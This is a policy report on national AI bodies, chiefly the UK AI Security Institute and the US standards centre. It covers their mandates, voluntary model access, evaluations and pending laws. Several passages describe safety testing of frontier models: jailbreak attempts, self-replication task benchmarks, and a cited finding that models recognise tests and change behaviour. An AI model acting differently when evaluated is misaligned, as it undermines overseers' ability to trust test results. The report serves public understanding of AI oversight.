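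Egypt has one of the older examples, a National Council for Artificial Intelligence that its cabinet approved in November 2019. The communications minister chairs the council, and its members come from government, universities and business. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate*, the council develops the national strategy, follows up on how ministries carry it out, and identifies priorities. It also recommends training programmes, but it has no laboratory and its listed responsibilities do not include doing research.

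In January 2026 the Egyptian cabinet approved expanding the council's work to include quantum computing, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and lengthening its name to match. Digital Policy Alert records the cabinet's approval but still lists the change as "under deliberation", perhaps because a formal decree was still outstanding. A council can take on new fields more easily than an institute, which would have to hire specialists such as quantum physicists.

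Two more governments set up steering bodies in the summer of 2026. Kenya's cabinet created its own standing committee to coordinate AI policy across government (Etyang, 2026, *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*). A month later, Malta's government announced a council to oversee its own AI projects, chaired by the country's chief AI officer (Government of Malta, 2026, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Governance Council*).

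A country can have both an AI research centre and a body that oversees AI. Nigeria planned a trust of ten AI experts and two ministers to raise money and guide AI development, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*, an entry in the OECD's policy database. The entry lists NCAIR, the research centre, as the responsible organisation, so NCAIR would help organise a body that oversees its own field.

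Two new bodies, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Rwanda, are harder to classify. The UAE approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority in June 2026. It reports directly to the cabinet and takes over the work of three older bodies: an office for AI and the digital economy, a data office, and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* lists its responsibilities as the national AI strategy, proposals for laws, government data and the platforms that run on that data. The authority steers policy but, unlike a council, also operates systems. Its mandate also includes research, as one means of building national skills, though this comes near the end of a long list.

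Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026, the country's first institution devoted to AI, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The minister responsible, Paula Ingabire, said several institutions were working on AI but none had a single mandate to drive it nationally. She said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that the agency would coordinate projects, invest in research and local talent, and help companies sell what they build.

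Rwanda already had a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on policy and regulatory experiments, and the minister said that the agency would not replace it. The agency's main role is therefore to put AI to use. In June it still had no management team, so it is too early to know how much research it will fund or do.

### Do these mandates include safety, standards or regulation?

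Mostly they don't. The table gives the words that come closest to settling the question for each body.

| Body | Safety | Standards | Regulation | Deciding words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4I, Italy | No | No | No | "applied scientific research, technology transfer" (translated) | AI4I |
| ICAIRE, Saudi Arabia | Ethics only | No | No | "providing recommendations" | MENA Startup Digest |
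| NCAIR, Nigeria | No | No | No | "promote research and development" | NCAIR |
| National council, Egypt | In passing | No | Advice only | "recommending national policies" | Middle East AI News |
| AI and Data Authority, UAE | Information security only | Yes | Federal bodies only | "ensuring compliance across federal entities" | Dubai Media Office |
| National AI agency, Rwanda | Yes | No | Unclear | "ethics and safety" | The New Times |

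The entries for Italy are the most certain because they are based on the law itself, and the others on official descriptions and news reports.

AI4I works on AI safety without a mandate to do so. Its security laboratory studies threats to AI systems and ways of finding their weaknesses. This is close to what a safety institute does, but AI4I does it as research for industry and has no duty to test frontier models or warn ministers about them. It also helps companies with cybersecurity and legal compliance. That is useful to a small manufacturer facing the EU's AI Act, but it puts AI4I on the side of the companies that must comply.

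In Nigeria, NCAIR's parent agency, NITDA, has the power to regulate. The NITDA Act of 2007 empowers it to develop "standards, guidelines and regulations for the Nigerian digital economy", according to the legal publisher Chambers. When NCAIR opened, the minister at the time spoke of a "regulatory sandbox", an arrangement for testing technology under controlled conditions. But he expected it to speed up the centre's work, which is a reason to count it as promotion rather than regulation.

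A Nigerian bill would let NITDA, the research centre's parent agency, audit companies, suspend AI systems that pose imminent risks, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's annual revenue in Nigeria, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. NITDA would then have a conflict of interest much like the one the EAII would face as a regulator. The research centre's engineers would be the obvious people to advise on an audit, but some of the audited companies might be their partners or customers. A rule separating research from regulation inside NITDA would help.

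The Emirati authority has the strongest power of the six, but over other parts of government. It sets standards for managing data and AI and must make sure that federal bodies follow them. A ministry would have to answer to it for a badly run chatbot, but a private bank apparently would not. Egypt's council has less power. The cabinet wanted the council's wider remit to lead to "regulatory and ethical frameworks", but the council only recommends them, and someone else has to adopt and enforce them.

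Only Rwanda's agency has safety among its main fields of work. The minister did not say what the safety work would involve, which could range from writing guidelines for hospitals to testing models that Rwandan companies buy from abroad. She said the agency was designed to solve five problems: slow implementation and shortages of data, computing power, talent and investment.

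## What can the UK AI Security Institute do without legal powers?

The UK AI Security Institute evaluates the safety of frontier models, which most research institutes don't do. If a developer agrees, the institute can examine a model before release, report the results to the developer and to ministers, and publish some of them. It can't demand to see a model, order changes to it or stop its release. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the institute's expertise but pointed out that it "is not a regulator".

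### From taskforce to security institute

When the institute replaced the taskforce in November 2023, it took over the work on safety but not the work of building up British AI. In the founding paper, the government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This was a modest aim, since a government can anticipate a dangerous model without being able to do anything about it.

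The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its current mission as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Unlike the earlier version, this one doesn't mention humanity and names governments as the recipients of the institute's work. Both versions are about knowledge, and neither gives the institute anything to enforce.

The February 2025 announcement of the institute's new name, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, gave examples of the risks the government had in mind. They included weapons and cyberattacks, which the institute already tested for, as well as fraud and child sexual abuse. The criminal misuse team was to work on such crimes with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A written statement published by UK Parliament also lists partners in defence and intelligence, including the Defence Science and Technology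 Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The AI Security Institute's remit no longer includes bias or freedom of speech, and observers disagree about whether the mandate grew or shrank overall. The OECD's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes it as broader because it now covers both safety and security. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls it narrower because it leaves out discrimination and wider harms to society. Both are partly right, since the institute took on more crime and less social policy. The boundary also seems fairly loose in practice. The institute's home page features its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, and persuasion is at least as much a social question as a security one.

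The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised a different worry in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence, which the group considers risky because the models have security weaknesses of their own. But the announcement said the laboratory would help to assess risks, so it is weak evidence that the UK institute would help the armed forces to use AI.

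No act of Parliament provides for any of this, and the institute has no legal existence apart from the government. It is also slightly unclear which department hosts it. The institute's website still lists it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since reorganised its departments, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made his main statement on AI security in October 2026 through the Cabinet Office.

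The institute has informal access to the top of government. In early 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In November the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Andy Burnham.

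### How an evaluation comes about

The institute needs a developer's consent to evaluate a model before release. At Bletchley, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others made a non-binding commitment to testing, according to Tech Monitor. The institute then makes arrangements with individual developers, such as its memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. A memorandum of this kind sets out how two parties intend to work together and is usually not legally enforceable.

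The developer then gives the institute access to the model. The timing matters a great deal, because before release the developer can still retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch. Testing after release is easier to arrange, and the institute needs no permission to examine an open-weight model because anyone can download it. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such findings can help ministers plan cyber defences, but criminals can download the models on the same day as the institute.

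The tests cover several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model might have to find a weakness in a practice system and break in. In chemistry and biology, testers check whether a model gives knowledge or troubleshooting help that would bring someone closer to making a weapon. Tests of autonomy measure whether a model can complete long tasks by itself, including the steps it would need to copy itself onto another computer. Testers also try to get past a model's safeguards, since a refusal that a user can get round with a clever prompt offers little protection.

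The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that evaluations before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. If the developer disagrees with a finding, the institute and ministers can object, but the developer can still release the model. Narayan had no power to order companies to withhold a model, so he appealed to them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

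Publication is the last step, and the public sees only some of the results. There are good reasons to withhold some, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But refusals can also stay secret because, as Rost points out, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model before release.

Even when a developer cooperates, tests can't give the institute certainty, and a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because a different prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Models can also recognise tests and change their behaviour. Rost cites a study in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80% accuracy.

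### Inspect, grants and the Trends Report

The institute built Inspect, an open-source software tool for running these tests. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. The procedure can be as simple as asking a question, or it can give the model a computer and let it take many steps. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run the same tasks on a new model, or change the scoring, without rebuilding the whole test.

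Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This gives the British institute some influence that doesn't depend on law. When another country tests a model with Inspect, it follows British choices about how to build and record a test. This influence would also continue if a minister closed the institute, since anyone could keep using the code.

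Inspect is an informal route to common standards, and the government wants the institute to pursue them more deliberately. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) said the institute would take "a significant role in shaping our collective understanding of technical standards". This is a commitment to influence standards, but not to set them.

The institute also funds outside researchers. The largest of its early programmes, the Alignment Project, began in 2025 with £15 million from the institute and its partners for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against expanding its grant-making much further, because its technical staff are its scarcest resource and other bodies can hand out grants.

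The institute's best-known publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on its testing. By then, frontier models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years of experience. They also succeeded more than 60% of the time on benchmark tasks for self-replication. These tasks test the separate steps a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power. Completing them one at a time in a laboratory is much easier than spreading unnoticed in the real world, and Rost notes that real-world replication remained unlikely under conditions at the time. The numbers are a year old, and models have improved considerably since.

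The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The Associated Press comparison mentioned earlier implies a budget of about $80 million a year. Both numbers are large for a government research team but small compared with the resources of the companies it tests, which can each spend more than the institute's annual budget on training a single model.

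### Seventeen days without new models

For most of its existence, the institute could answer critics of its reliance on voluntary cooperation by pointing to its access to AI companies. In a debate on 20 May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the responsible minister called it one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies.

That September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the next day that the institute would not get new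 models from either company.

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access", although the UK had lost access and then regained it. By then the institute's scientists were evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

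The gap was short and may have done little harm, but it exposed a weakness that discussions of voluntary access had mostly overlooked. Critics had worried that a company might refuse access, but in this case a foreign government asked the companies to do so. Britain regained access through diplomacy. The institute's scientific reputation may have helped the diplomats, but it had not prevented the request.

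### How a political theorist's questions rate the institute

Rost's April 2026 paper is the most systematic attempt to rate the institute's position. It applies six requirements from political theory to the institute and five other arrangements, one for governing nuclear material and the rest for governing AI. These include sentencing software in American courts, US regulation of medical devices, and AI companies' voluntary commitments.

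Each arrangement gets the same six questions and, for each, one of four ratings. "Strong" means that working mechanisms meet the requirement, and "adequate" that they mostly do, with minor gaps. "Strained" means that they meet it partly and can't close the gaps without reform. An arrangement is "failing" if it does not meet the core requirement and has no working mechanism that could. The UK results were:

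| Requirement | Question, simplified | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get public reasons they could accept? | Strained | Created by ministers; mandate changed twice in 15 months |
| Accountability | Can someone see conduct, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Adequate | Published reports and scrutiny by Parliament |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | No power to require changes or block a release |
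| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Companies can withdraw cooperation at will |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works best? | Adequate | Cooperation abroad and shared tools |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive stress? | Strained | No basis in law and nothing to replace it |

Rost made all the ratings alone. The paper gives the evidence and criteria for each, so that others can dispute a particular rating, and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably differ, especially between "adequate" and "strained". This is a fair approach for a first study, but the ratings are one person's judgment, not measurements.

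The "failing" for corrigibility is the easiest rating to defend, because it follows almost directly from the institute's lack of powers. It is harder to compare with Rost's rating of the companies' own voluntary commitments, which get the better mark of "strained" because companies can correct their own systems. But the question was about outside mechanisms, and the commitments provide none. Rost admits that a reviewer could argue for "failing" there too. If both are "failing", the British arrangement is no worse than having no institute at all, which seems right, since the institute hardly makes it more difficult for a company to fix its own model.

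The "adequate" rating for accountability looks generous. Most of the evidence for it concerns how open the institute is about its own work, through its reports, the Inspect code and its appearances before MPs, not whether developers are accountable. By Rost's own definition, accountability requires a body that can impose consequences, and the institute can't impose any on developers. Two ratings would be more accurate, perhaps "adequate" for the institute's accountability to Parliament and a lower one for the companies' accountability to the public.

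### Would legal powers help?

The committee of MPs thinks that Britain needs these legal powers. Its November report identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including no statutory power to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a deployment. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. A developer that agrees with the institute about a danger will probably fix it without a law, so legal powers matter most when the two disagree and the developer has a launch date to meet.

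The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, made a similar case in 2024. It wanted the AI Security Institute and other regulators to have a right to access models, training data and documentation, and a power to block products that appeared too unsafe. The campaign group ControlAI goes further and proposes making the AI Security Institute an independent regulator that enforces safety standards for frontier models.

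Supporters of the voluntary arrangement reply that it brought speed, talent and access. Their points about speed and talent are well founded. Ministers announced a taskforce and turned it into a working institute within seven months, while a promised law on frontier AI has been pending for two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has recruited leading researchers for less than they could earn in companies, and people who accept a pay cut to study new models might not accept one to process licence applications.

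Access has been the weakest of the three since September. Still, developers plausibly speak more freely to a research partner than to an inspector who might fine them. An engineer will be more careful about mentioning an odd result if the remark could be used in enforcement. But this benefit lasts only while companies choose to cooperate, and the institute can't tell how much they leave out.

These replies are mostly arguments against turning the institute into a regulator, and they are much weaker as arguments against giving someone else the power to require access. A minister or an existing regulator could hold that power and use it only when a developer refused, while the institute went on doing research and running tests. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate early, and the institute's staff would not have to become enforcement officers. Developers might talk less freely with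 the institute, though, since they would know its findings could lead to an order.

In his October speech, Narayan said that Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, initially with four inspectors, because earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the story to argue that laws need expert institutions. It can also be used to argue that expert institutions need legal powers, since the four inspectors had the legal right to enter a mill, while the AI Security Institute has no comparable right despite having 25 times as many specialists.

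A British law alone would not have solved the problem of September 2026. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain. But if the White House then asked American companies to withhold their models from British testers, the companies would have to refuse one government or the other, and their simplest option might be to launch later in Britain.

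Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Britain has no frontier general-purpose developer of its own and depends on foreign models, including for finding security flaws before attackers do. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The harm is real, but these figures don't measure how much a testing law would add to it. Britain reached 7% without any law on frontier AI, so other causes must explain its delays, and the EU figure is only four percentage points higher.

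Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make the institute less dependent on early access by having it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the private firms that test and verify AI systems for customers. The institute would develop Inspect into an industry standard and help define what a trustworthy tester must be able to do. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could then certify the firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. The wider role would also make the institute a little more like its Ethiopian counterpart, with a similar potential conflict of interest.

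### Where the law stands in December 2026

The institute still has no statutory basis. In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill that would make the testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but ministers do not run day to day. Parliament has not passed such a bill.

Instead, the government has turned to related legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services and the digital companies that supply them. Its central reporting rule would require organisations to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

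AI entered the bill late. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), ministers were exploring powers in early September to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to cover near misses and the loss of control over AI systems. That month the government also tabled a new clause that would go much further. Smith says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused.

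The clause would regulate frontier AI indirectly, through developers' customers. If an energy company used a particular model, or built something on an open-weight one, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. The clause would cover a model running in a power station more clearly than an unreleased one, which is the kind the institute most wants to see. Smith also complained, and even someone who wants the powers could reasonably agree, that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine very broad powers.

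The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. Business Quarter's account of the Commons stage does not mention the AI clause, and the clause's final form is uncertain. As Smith describes it, the clause would give the new powers to the government. The institute would be the obvious body to carry out the tests, but it would act on a minister's authority and still have no legal powers of its own.

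## What became of the US institute inside a standards agency?

The American institute dates from the same week as the British one. It now has its third name, but it still belongs to NIST, depends on voluntary agreements and gets $10 million a year. Its place in the government has changed much more. An order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which new models the government should examine early, and the institute's officials have begun to report informally to the White House.

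### Why a measurement agency?

NIST's ordinary business is measurement. It calibrates instruments and supplies laboratories with reference materials, samples of known composition for checking their equipment. It also writes guidelines and helps industry agree on standards. It can't license an AI model or fine a company for ignoring its advice.

NIST was a reasonable home for a testing body in 2023, because testing AI is largely a measurement problem. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model just by wording the questions differently. NIST had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that January, so it had staff who knew the subject and contacts at the companies. Developers were probably also more willing to cooperate because NIST couldn't punish them, as in Britain.

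A comparison with car safety in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News shows the drawback of this choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. NIST could run comparable tests on AI and publish the results, but another agency would have to prescribe the standards.

When the White House announced the institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would produce guidelines, benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute would also give regulators technical guidance on issues such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing algorithmic discrimination, while agencies that already had legal powers would handle enforcement. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements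 giving it access to models before release.

The institute had little money for its work. According to the wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and its initial $10 million in funding followed in March. By December its consortium had more than 280 member organisations. A staff of about a dozen could collect comments from hundreds of members but thoroughly test only a few models.

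### Three names, two mandates

| Name | Date | Instrument | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | White House announcement | Guidelines and tests for AI safety |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Commerce secretary's statement | "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | September 2026 | Executive order on terminology | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |

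Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's name and mandate in June 2025. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about its partners, reproduces the mission sentence from that time, which makes the centre industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. Under the 2023 announcement, regulators were expected to use the institute's work. The newer text mentions regulation only as something foreign governments might impose on American companies.

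The testing task also became narrower. NIST tells the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves out discrimination. It is less clear whether this excludes the loss of human control over AI, because people disagree about how far that risk can be demonstrated in advance. The centre must look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Dominance is an odd aim for a measurement agency, since a standard is most useful when other countries accept it willingly.

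In March 2026, slides by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: helping spread AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of them mentions testing for dangerous capabilities. Going by the slides alone, the centre had become mainly a promoter of American technology.

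Its actual work that spring was closer to its old job. In April it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security testing and research. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they cover tests before and after release and build on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions. So the centre gained access to more developers after the word "safety" was removed from its name, although the agreements remained voluntary.

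The second renaming stems from the White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for use in federal law.

Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The new term therefore covers exactly what the old one did, including quite simple systems that make predictions or recommendations. Agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its original name.

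The centre's new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", reversing the order in the previous name. The change may not mean much, since the new order may just have made a better acronym.

### What does Executive Order 14409 ask of developers?

An earlier order has mattered more for the centre's work. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 deals with new models, and works roughly like this:

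1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days.
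4. The developer then gives early access to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, is the source for the first step, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is the main source for the others. Early access for partners makes sense because a model that can find security holes can help a power company close them before attackers get the same model.

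The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release. The government also needs some information about a model before the 30 days start, to work out whether the model meets the threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA has applied it consistently.

The length of access was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a May draft that the administration had rejected. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry wanted 14. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies consult, which gives the centre's parent department a say, but the NSA still makes the decision.

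The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The tests measure models' offensive cyber abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), which adds that AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. As described, the framework doesn't cover help with biological or chemical weapons, although both are in the centre's mandate.

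On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question was already a practical one, because the White House had asked American developers in September to withhold new models from the British institute.

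Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It isn't one in the strict sense, because a licence requires somebody who can refuse it and the order makes participation voluntary. But the September episode partly supports the description. Nobody has cited a law behind the White House's request, yet the British institute still lost access. If companies treat White House requests as binding, a voluntary review can delay a release much as a compulsory one would.

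### Three testing programmes, two of them at NIST

The order leaves the centre's role uncertain. Reuters reports that CAISI plays a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release, but it is hard to say what part without the text. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the order's benchmark is classified. The centre might supply testers and methods to the NSA, or mostly handle the risks that the framework leaves out.

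NIST also launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that is easy to confuse with the centre's. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls it the AI Technology Evaluation. A different part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs the new testbed, according to a NIST news list.

| | Framework under Order 14409 | The centre's agreements | AI Technology Evaluation |
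|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | NSA, Treasury and CISA | CAISSI | Another NIST division |
| Measures | Hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Performance in selected areas |
| Main feature | Classified threshold | Voluntary access before and after release | Test data kept from developers |

The test data in the NIST programme are "sequestered", meaning that NIST keeps them private. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers from public tests. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. Keeping the data hidden removes most of this problem and gives researchers a fairer measure of how well a model does a job.

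That is traditional NIST work and much less sensitive than the centre's. A model that scores badly at summarising documents, for example, might embarrass its developer but is not a national security risk.

### Who runs the centre?

The centre has had no permanent head since July 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

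Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. That would be around the time of the April firing. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

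On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described an informal reporting arrangement that may have been a first step in this plan or what remained of it. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other, and a White House official gave a reason for the move instead of denying it.

The reason was that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, because Order 14409 requires the centre to work with the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, and a small unit within a Commerce Department agency is organisationally distant from all three.

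It is less certain that the move would solve the problem, because the White House itself has several people in charge of AI. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton also leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That would make the report due around the beginning of February 2027. The centre's staff could end up getting instructions from Clayton, Kratsios, Cairncross and Lutnick.

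Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

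No one has reported that any of the centre's findings were altered, but the centre was never independent in law. It belongs to a department whose head, a political appointee, rewrote its mandate in 2025. NIST gave it some distance from daily politics and a habit of publishing. The British institute is also close to its government, but it still publishes results that outsiders can examine.

This makes the end of the American reports more worrying than the question of whom the centre answers to. The Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular models had suddenly stopped. In late November, the latest assessment on the centre's page was still that of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The assessment has CAISI in its title, so it predates the centre's renaming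 in September.

The centre continued to publish guidance, however. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing advice on how organisations should prepare for AI-related incidents (NSA (2026)). On 24 November it released a draft on measuring "uplift", NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with an AI system's help and what they can do without it. A test might give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory task.

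The centre still publishes general work, such as its advice on measuring uplift, but it has stopped publishing reports on individual models, so researchers can't read how much uplift it has found in a new American model. Some secrecy is reasonable, for the same reason the British institute withholds details about pathogens. But the centre could publish a short summary that leaves out the dangerous details. Without one, nobody outside the government can tell whether the critics are right to fear softened findings.

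The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. In September he had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, although the centre would be an obvious choice.

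### Two proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published its proposals a month before the Associated Press report. They concern Order 14409 more than the centre. The group mainly objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, no outside expert could notice.

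It proposes that the Defense Department name certain federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and staff with cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The group admits that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist.

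The proposal would make technical mistakes easier to catch. The assessors would be independent of OpenAI and Google, which would help guard against lenient tests. The proposal would offer less protection against government pressure for a particular result, because the assessors' laboratories depend on federal contracts and already work for some of the agencies whose standards they would be checking.

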